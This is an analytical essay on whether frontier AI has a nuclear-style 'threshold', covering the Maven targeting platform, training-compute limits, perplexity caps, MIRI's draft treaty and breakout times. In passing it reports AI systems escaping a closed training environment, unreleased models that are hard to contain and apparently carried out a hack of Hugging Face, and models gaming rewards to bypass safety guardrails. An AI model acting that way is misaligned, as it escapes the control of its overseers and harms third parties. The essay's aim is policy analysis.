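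The cause of the campaign's worst known error is also in dispute. On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that by September, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review had told Bloomberg they blamed old intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Pentagon had not published the review by late October, and nobody has shown publicly what part, if any, Claude played.

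A dispute over contract terms then showed how quickly a military can change models. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, Scientific American reported.

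The technical work of switching took longer than the contract. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told reporters that Maven had switched "months ago" and that about 90% of the overall move was complete. In October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Sankar says the change didn't hinder operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026).

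So the step exists, but how long it takes depends on what a military already has. Maven took nine years to grow from a project on drone video into a system that could run a campaign of this size. Claude went from an announced partnership to use in a major war in about fifteen months. Its replacements were running in Maven within about half a year, while the United States was still dealing with Iran. A state builds the platform once, and each better model can then use the same data feeds, trained users and links to weapons. A state with such a platform is like a nuclear hedger that has already built and tested everything except the uranium core.

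Maven's record also shows what no model can supply. The military could hit 13,000 targets only because factories had already made the weapons.

### How the gap differs from one use to another

The gap between a frontier model and military power is smallest for attacks on software. An attacker can get a copy of a widely used program and privately have a model search it for flaws. The attacker doesn't need to build much hardware, because the attack does its damage through the victim's own pipelines, water plants or military computers. The attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working attack, get into the network and stay hidden, but a capable model can help with all of that.

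Breaking into a particular, well-guarded network takes longer. The makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, had to know in detail what equipment was installed there. Such an attack can also stop working overnight if the victim fixes the flaw it exploits. Fearon thinks an AI that could remove every enemy intrusion and disable the enemy's communications at the same time would greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while, but he doesn't know whether that is realistic. If both sides could merely penetrate each other's systems, he expects a mild calming effect, because neither would trust its own equipment enough to start a complicated operation.

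Intelligence and targeting come next. A state without a platform like Maven would have to collect the data feeds, make incompatible systems work together and retrain its staff before a better model made much difference. After that, the gains can be large. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

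The model is often the smaller part of the work of building autonomous drones. Cheap drones can't carry the computers that a frontier model needs, so they run small, specialised programs. A frontier model can help engineers write those programs, but it can't make motors, batteries or explosives. The enemy also adapts. In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies to steer drones through long fibre-optic cables. Adopting drones early still helps, and Fearon credits them with helping Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

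The gap is longest for new weapons, because AI speeds up design much more than construction. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to an American nuclear warhead typically take a decade, and that the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, isn't due for completion until 2031. AI could shorten some of this work, but prototypes still have to pass trials. A new code-breaking method is the exception, since a spy agency could use it on stored intercepted messages the same day.

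| Use | Work left once the model exists | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in widely used software | Write the attack and get into the network | Days to weeks |
| Attack on one guarded network | Learn the equipment, gain access, rehearse | Months or more |
| Targeting, with a platform like Maven | Connect the model to classified systems, train users | Several months to a year or so |
| Targeting, without a platform | Assemble data, build the software, change procedures | Several years |
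| Drones already in service | Write, test and install new software | Weeks to months |
| A new drone fleet | Design, production, crews | One to several years |
| New physical weapons | Prototypes, trials, production | Several years to over a decade |

The times are inferences from the cases above, and those for cyberattacks are the least certain because attackers rarely disclose their timelines. Several of the gaps are at least as long as Iran's was in June 2025. AI differs from the bomb mainly in having many gaps of different lengths, rather than one short gap. The leading military powers have already crossed some of them.

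### Could a lead in AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A state could gain all these advantages and still lack a decisive strategic advantage. Pruet and colleagues cite two well-known essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, which explore how even a small lead in AI might give one country such an advantage. To impose its will on everyone, that country would have to overcome nuclear-armed states.

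Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. Before 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the cities behind it, so size and wealth decided most major contests. A nuclear state can destroy those cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. Fearon compares the old contests to wrestling matches and nuclear ones to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet it is quite secure against invasion.

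This protection depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to defeat this capability. An attacker could destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched.

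Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. They move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. But the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine has probably failed.

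Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. It would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% each, it would have about a one in ten chance of missing at least one. The attacker also can't rehearse the operation, so it wouldn't know whether its 99% estimate was right.

The other two routes have similar problems. States can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks more rigorously. Fearon also expects any outage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A state can counter missile defences with decoys and missiles that change course, or it can avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

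All of this assumes that defenders have time to respond. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so the field would make a century of progress in the following decade. Before the United States had deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, the science would be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be at the end of the submarines' service.

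That scenario weakens Fearon's case, but it concerns knowledge, and the attacker would still have to build and place the sensors. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater vehicles, some of them in enemy-controlled waters. The gap between a model and a fielded capability protects the defender here. Lalwani grants that a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for rivals to adapt, could change this. The United States had temporary openings from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, but it never attempted a first strike.

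In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that there will be a single moment to exploit. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Many of its advantages would take years to become tangible, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make goods.

He makes two separate predictions. The stronger is that turning models into physical military power will be slow, which Maven and the submarines both support. His other prediction, that models will improve gradually, could fail if AI takes over the research that produces more capable AI (recursive self-improvement). Even then, manufacturing would delay new weapons for some time, but it would not slow an attack on software.

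Nuclear weapons also protect only states that have them or have an ally willing to use them. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state defeat a non-nuclear opponent, or take territory that a nuclear opponent doesn't consider vital. He mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore be close to decisive against some countries but not all.

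### What rivals believe

Governments act on what they think a rival can do, and they may not draw the line between a model and a deployed military capability where an engineer would. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a company laboratory based in London, as American state power.

A Chinese planner who assumed that the American military could draw on some frontier laboratory, though not necessarily on any particular one, would have been right. A company's research results aren't weapons, and the company may refuse to help. Anthropic did refuse to give the Pentagon everything it wanted, but the Pentagon soon had OpenAI, Google and xAI to turn to, and it kept Maven running.

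Beliefs about how much a lead is worth may be further from the truth. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads, 16% of America's 3,700. AI Frontiers suggests that leaders would never accept 16% of a rival's AI capability, because they tend to see AI as a contest that one side wins outright. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy says that AI "will decide the future." Outsiders can count warheads, but they have no agreed way to predict performance in battle from a model's test scores, so reassuring evidence is hard to find.

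Mazarr sees less alarm, writing that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This is compatible with Xiao's finding, since a government may regard an American laboratory as part of American power and still think it has years to catch up. The danger would come if it stopped believing it had that time.

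### Where owning the model is enough

The claim that frontier AI has no weaponization step is true when the model's output is itself the weapon, such as a working cyberattack or a method of breaking codes. It is nearly true when the output is a decision and the machinery to carry it out already exists, as it did in Iran. It is false when somebody has to manufacture something new, most clearly when the attack must work completely the first time, as a disarming nuclear strike must.

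Two states with identical model weights can therefore differ greatly in military power. A country with few missiles and no equivalent of Maven could start looking for software flaws with a stolen American model at once, but it would be years away from a campaign like the one against Iran. The United States has already done most of the work needed to get from a new model to that kind of campaign, so a promise not to begin that work would come too late to reassure anyone.

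## At what points could a state stop its AI development?

The United States has already given its armed forces a frontier model, but it could still stop at other points. It could decline to train a stronger model, keep such a model inside the company that made it, or bar companies from letting AI run the research that produces the next model. Most people who propose such limits want to keep AI under human control or protect a country from its suppliers. Few aim to reassure a rival state, and a limit can improve safety considerably while leaving a rival as worried as before.

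A stable stopping point in AI development must meet the same four conditions as a stable nuclear threshold: there must be a further step to take, the step must be visible, it must take long enough for rivals to respond, and the state must benefit from stopping short of it.

### Chips and talent without a frontier model

The earliest point at which a state could stop is before training a frontier model at all. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) recommend something like this for Europe in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. They think Europe can't afford to compete with American and Chinese companies, since a fully independent set of European digital technologies would cost an estimated $300 billion and take a decade. But if Europe only buys foreign models, it has nothing to fall back on when a supplier cuts it off. They therefore propose "AI latency", the capacity to build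 a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. Their main example of latency is Japan's nuclear industry.

A group of willing countries would build on what each already has, such as the AI company Mistral in France. They would learn together how to adapt open-weight models and distil them, which means training one model on another's answers. They would also pay for shared computers and datasets, train specialists for every stage of the work, and have government offices practise switching suppliers. To avoid losing time arguing, they would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions. The proposal includes a commitment modelled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

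Japan could use its nuclear latency to build a weapon its rivals fear, but if Europe used its AI latency, it would only have a weaker model than the ones the United States and China already own. Rivals have no need to fear that, so Europe has no restraint to offer in a bargain. Ward-Jackson and McBride expect Europe's latency to provide some deterrence, and they may be right, because a supplier gains less by cutting off a customer who can cope. But a large oil reserve deters an embargo in the same way, and its owner isn't considered a threshold state.

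Stopping short of a frontier model may not be good insurance. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that any strategy short of building one is a bet, for instance that models will become a commodity or that cheaper followers will keep up. The bet fails if a lead of some months lets the leader pull further ahead. Followers who learn by copying also need access to the models they copy, and when Leicht spoke, an American export control had made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable in every market. He estimated that a real frontier project, shared among several middle powers, would cost about $500 billion over four years.

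A true threshold state in AI would have everything it needed for a frontier model and choose not to train one. If it still had to build the data centres, rivals would have plenty of warning, because a big one realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, by Leicht's estimate. A state could stably stop here, but the United States and China passed this point years ago.

### A limit on training

A state that already trains frontier models could agree to train none beyond a certain size or strength. This is the closest equivalent to the 3.67% limit on enrichment in the 2015 Iran deal. The simplest version limits the compute used to train a model.

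A limit on training compute gets weaker with time because developers keep finding ways to get a stronger model from the same amount of arithmetic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed all of those models. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly just to hold capability where it was, whereas the gap between 3.67% uranium and bomb material stays the same.

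Zach Stein-Perlman raises a related problem in a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). If an agreement restricts only the models that companies train, their researchers will keep improving the methods, and the companies can use several years of improvements at once when the agreement ends or somebody breaks it. He would rather restrict both research and the compute available to AI companies. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium as the stockpile grew, but they would have no comparable way to measure unpublished ideas.

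A state that stops at a training limit would still have to take an important step to build a more advanced system, but the time needed for that step shrinks even while everyone obeys the limit. How much of a violation rivals could see depends on whether they can track chips and electricity use. The limit would benefit a leading state only if its main competitors accepted it too.

### A stronger model kept inside the company

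A developer could also train the stronger model but not release it. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI in which some people would keep future frontier models for internal use only and others would stop training new ones. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have had trouble containing them in internal tests. Charts that Anthropic published in December show three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 points out that the newest scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

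Withholding a model helps protect the public, because criminals can't rent it and engineers get more time to test it. It does much less to reassure a rival state, because the model is just as capable before its release as after. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A foreign intelligence service could reasonably conclude that these models can already do serious work, and that the American government could ask for them.

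Secrecy may even worry the rival more. Once a model is on sale, foreigners can test it, use it to repair their own software and learn from its answers. If the company keeps the model to itself, they have to guess how far ahead the Americans are. Leicht describes the underlying fear that a country with exclusive use of the best model for perhaps a year could turn that access into a growing lead in research and software.

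A rival has reasons to be less alarmed. The armed forces would still have to connect the model to weapons, which is risky when its own makers struggle to control it. But both obstacles could be temporary, and a cyberattack would need only the company's own data centre. The nuclear counterpart is a finished bomb that its owner never displays.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson was talking about danger from the model itself, but a rival government could say the same about danger from whoever controls it.

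### Stopping before AI improves itself

Rivals most fear a lead that keeps growing by itself, and recursive self-improvement is the most likely way to get one. A state that stopped just short of recursive self-improvement would be giving up something comparable to weaponization. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

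Some people at the companies want a weaker rule. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight," which does not rule out self-improvement that people supervise.

It is hard to define the point at which AI research becomes too automated to allow. A model that corrects an engineer's training code is already speeding up work on its successor. A law against all such help would ban ordinary work at AI companies, while a company could get around a law against fully automated research by having one person sign off on the results. Uranium enrichment is also a matter of degree, but physicists can calculate how much work it takes to turn 3.67% enriched uranium into bomb material, whereas nobody can yet calculate how much automation would lead to runaway AI progress.

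Rivals would have trouble telling when a state had started using AI to build its successor, because the same model on the same chips can write software for a bank one day and for its own successor the next. Kaplan proposes tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, along with general capability and the ability to evade monitoring, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article. Rivals would badly want to know how much AI was speeding up research, but they would have to take the company's word for it.

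Other governments would probably have very little time to respond to a state on the verge of AI self-improvement, because it already has the model, chips and researchers and only has to put them to work. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks may help the company's own staff test a model, but would be of little use to a foreign government that needed months to notice a violation and respond.

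Stopping here is attractive because a state could keep most of what AI offers. It could sell its models, use them in hospitals and factories, and keep improving them at the speed of human researchers. But if every state stopped here, each would be very tempted to cheat, because a state that cheated alone might gain the lead the others had given up.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

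They suggest using perplexity to measure progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had recommended it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as a metric that all developers could share.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, meaning the next word or piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible token. Perplexity shows how good these predictions are on text that the model has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens, let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next. Then

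log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, the same as for a blind choice among four options. A lower score is better.

OpenAI runs the test on its internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, uncertainty fell from about 2.7 equally likely options per token for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the later model.

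Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but, in a passage Davidmanheim quotes, says he doesn't know what they will be. Anyone setting a limit on this scale would therefore be guessing where the danger starts. The limits are also meant to be relative to people, but the scale doesn't show where people fall on it.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply. He considers loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. The most serious is that it covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and loss doesn't measure the abilities the model gains that way. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability, oaoage reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than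 its o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 on the index against 149 for o3. A limit at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Loss can also miss years of progress. thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its score by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. Stein-Perlman likewise thinks a developer could easily make its perplexity worse while losing almost none of the abilities it cares about. Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. One danger, according to Mills, is that models get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and may bypass safety guardrails if cheating earns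 a higher score.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare as well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for. That may be true between two American companies that want to cooperate, but a Chinese inspector would need access to the model and a test that both governments trusted.

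The proposal has no enforcement so far. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of an opening offer, but even a well-enforced version might not reassure a rival state. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so the limit would rise as American developers got better at controlling their models, and a powerful model that reliably obeys its owner may threaten the owner's enemies more than one that doesn't.

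### Giving up certain military uses

Finally, a state could develop and sell AI without restriction but promise not to use it for particular military purposes. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Ford 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*). Both countries give up very little by promising this, since neither has much reason to want AI to make that decision.

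A rule that keeps people in military decisions is also easy to break. A commander could remove them by changing some software or a procedure, and satellites would not detect the change. Even Americans with access to their own military's records disagreed for months about how much AI was to blame for the strike on the school in Minab. A company's terms of use don't bind its government either, as the Pentagon showed when it replaced Anthropic. Developers might one day build restrictions into the models, but rival states would need some way to check them.

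Promises about hardware would be more convincing. If a state promised not to build the network of ocean sensors needed to track another state's nuclear submarines, rivals could watch for construction and would have time to respond. Such a promise would be ordinary arms control, restricting the sensors whether or not AI processed their data.

| Stopping point | Important step left? | Can rivals see it? | Slower than a response? | Does stopping pay? |
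|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and talent but no frontier model | Yes | Yes, if it needs new data centres | Yes, for most states | Yes, while suppliers are reliable |
| Limit on training | Yes, but it shrinks | Partly | Less so each year | Only if rivals stop too |
| Stronger model kept internal | No, except for military integration | No | Not for cyberattacks | Partly, since the owner can still use it |
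| No recursive self-improvement | Yes, with a blurred edge | Hardly | Probably not | Yes, unless a rival cheats |
| Limit relative to people | Yes, but the limit moves | Only with the developer's help | Unknown | Only if rivals stop too |
| No use for certain military purposes | Only where it needs new hardware | Hardware yes, software no | Hardware yes, software no | Usually, because it costs little |

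These judgements are rough, but for a state that already has frontier models, the only rows that meet all four conditions are those where the step requires new hardware.

### What stopping costs

A country with civilian reactors loses little income by not building a bomb, because the reactors produce the same electricity either way and there is no market for bombs. In AI, the advance that frightens rivals is often also the next commercial product, so stopping at almost any level would leave a country's developers without a better product to sell the next year.

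Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Anthropic has committed $895 billion to computing, and OpenAI $750 billion. Each commitment is about eleven times the company's current annual revenue and will be hard to pay, even over many years, unless sales keep growing. Leicht says that such companies depend on selling models nobody else has. If a free model reliably caught up after four months, they would have only four months to earn their money back. A company that stopped on its own would give its competitors all the time they needed to catch up.

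OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted short delays. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost," after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. A delay of weeks is weak evidence of whether they could stop for decades, as Japan has.

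The objection is strongest against a company that stops alone. If all the leading developers stopped at the same level, none would lose customers to a stronger model, and they could compete on price or on finding uses for their existing models. Nuclear hedging also has more drawbacks than the comparison suggests. A state that stops short of a weapon gives up little money, but if it has powerful enemies it may give up a good deal of security, and some Iranian officials may now think they gave up too much.

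A government could also decide that stopping is worth the losses to its companies and compensate them, but it has its own reasons to continue. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same post that proposes the limits, says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that fears a rival's lead will find that argument persuasive.

Nuclear restraint was easier when other countries rewarded it, with security guarantees or, in Iran's case, sanctions relief. Leicht recommends a similar deal to countries without frontier models, in which they would host data centres for American companies in return for the same access to new models as the American market. A country with such a deal could well be better off without its own frontier project. For the United States or China, the only comparable reward would be the other's restraint, which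 each would need a way to verify.

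## How long would an AI breakout take, and would rivals see it?

If the United States and China each offered restraint in return for the other's, each would want to know how much warning it would get of cheating. That depends on how long a cheater would need to reach the dangerous capability and how early its rival would notice. Physicists can calculate the time quite closely for uranium, and inspectors can watch much of the work, but the time for AI depends on chips that a state may already own and on research methods that change every month.

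### Setting a pause by breakout time

Most proposals for pausing AI development set a fixed limit, such as the strongest model that exists today. A proposal published in September 2026 bases the limit on time instead. Negotiators would first decide which capabilities are gravely dangerous. These would include fully autonomous recursive self-improvement and the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack. Negotiators would then set the limit low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from there would need at least two to three years to reach those capabilities.

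The idea comes from the 2015 Iran deal, but the target is longer than Iran's one year because a better AI model helps researchers write code, repair training runs and test ideas, so its successor arrives sooner. Enriched uranium doesn't speed up the centrifuges in this way. Enrichment gets quicker towards the end, but by a known amount, and nobody has an equivalent formula for AI.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a team has *D* years of work left at today's pace, and the pace doubles every *d* years. The team will finish after

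*T* = *d* × log₂(1 + *D* × ln 2 / *d*) years

Three years of work would take about 1.6 years if the pace doubled every year, and about 1.2 years if it doubled every six months. The proposal leaves room for errors of this size. Under the proposal, aiming for three years and getting one is preferable to aiming for one year and getting four months.

Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by limiting states to weaker models or fewer chips. They could also allow a state a stronger model if it kept half as many chips. If a more efficient training method leaked, the authority in charge could order developers to destroy the weights of the strongest permitted models and return to older ones.

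The target was already hard to meet when the proposal appeared. Its author guessed that full recursive self-improvement was only one to two years away, and so suggested destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models rather than just stopping at the existing frontier. But the same author put open-weight models only six to eight months behind, and nobody can recall weights that people around the world have downloaded. On these figures, destroying the leading models would extend the breakout time to between one and a half and just under three years at best. Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the delay. Unlike a country that ships its uranium abroad, a state that claims to have destroyed its weights could also still have a secret copy.

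### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty with specific numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these rules for training:

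- Anyone may train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without asking permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Developers may train existing models further, but with no more than 10^23 FLOP.

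The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. MIRI's *Summary* adds that a state would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, compared with ninety days under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, the other members could act to ensure that the departing state didn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

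The limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, used about 3×10^24 FLOP in training, three times the legal maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation.

### How chips determine breakout time

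An H100 can perform 9.9×10^14 operations a second at the precision on which the draft bases its unit. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a reasonable assumption is 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum. The length of a run is then

time in seconds = training compute / (number of chips × 4×10^14)

Sixteen chips perform 6.4×10^15 useful operations a second, so they would need about 1.6×10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table also includes a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the legal maximum, because developers already train far above that limit. By 2025 they had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. The last column shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a site of each size.

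| H100-equivalents | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Could governments find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years | Hard |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Yes |

Scher and colleagues calculate that the illegal run on 16 chips would take two years, not five. They assume that the developer uses less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed of an H100, and keeps the chips busy half the time. On either estimate, breaking the ban would take years with 16 hidden chips but could be done within a day with 100,000.

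A state could break the ban before it had a dangerous capability. A 10^24 run with 2025 methods would produce a model weaker than many that people already use. Even the times for 10^26 leave out failed runs, data preparation and the further training that turns a raw model into a useful agent. Large clusters also tend to waste more time on communication. A breakout would probably take longer than the times in the table, unless the state had done most of the preparation in advance.

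The same formula shows how few chips a state could keep if its rivals wanted a long warning. A state with about 8,000 H100s would need a year for a 10^26 run. A state with 100,000 would have to give up more than nine-tenths of them to need that long. Breakout time depends heavily on the machines a state is allowed to keep, for AI as for uranium.

MIRI's draft avoids such a sacrifice by letting states keep large data centres and run existing models on them under inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this makes breakout too quick. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen breakout to a decade or more, but the world would lose much of the benefit of existing AI. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that inspection and a strong will to enforce the rules would be enough. That is plausible for a small country caught with a hidden cluster,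 but much less so if China or the United States expels the inspectors, because its rivals might then have only weeks to agree on a response.

Finding the data centres would not solve this problem. The largest are the easiest to find, but they can also finish a forbidden training run soonest. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one.

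### Why a fixed limit wears out

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a developer would need one twenty-seventh as much, so sixteen unmonitored chips could produce in about ten weeks a model that would take them five years now. After a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, would achieve what a run of 10^24 achieves today.

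Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to the same estimate. That equals almost two years of ordinary progress. A state that made such a discovery in secret could shorten its breakout time without buying more chips, and photographs of its facilities would not reveal the change.

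For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues think the restriction is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors at permitted training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest banned research. But this research doesn't need a factory, and a small team could test many ideas on a cluster below the limit.

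Developers can also get more from a trained model by letting it reason for longer before it answers, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that this extra computation can add new capabilities without a new training run. Restricting it would require a limit on chips or on what people may do with them, because a limit on training does not cover it.

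OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests how easily computing power moves from restricted to unrestricted work. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company allowed staff to run it only in more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models had more computing power to begin with, so a 17% increase in the amount assigned to them made up for about 85% of the loss. This is one week at one company, but a state under a treaty would have the same reason to use its idle chips.

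### How much AI speeds up AI research

The September proposal assumes that AI shortens its own development time. By autumn 2026 the leading developers had begun to publish figures on this.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. That figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

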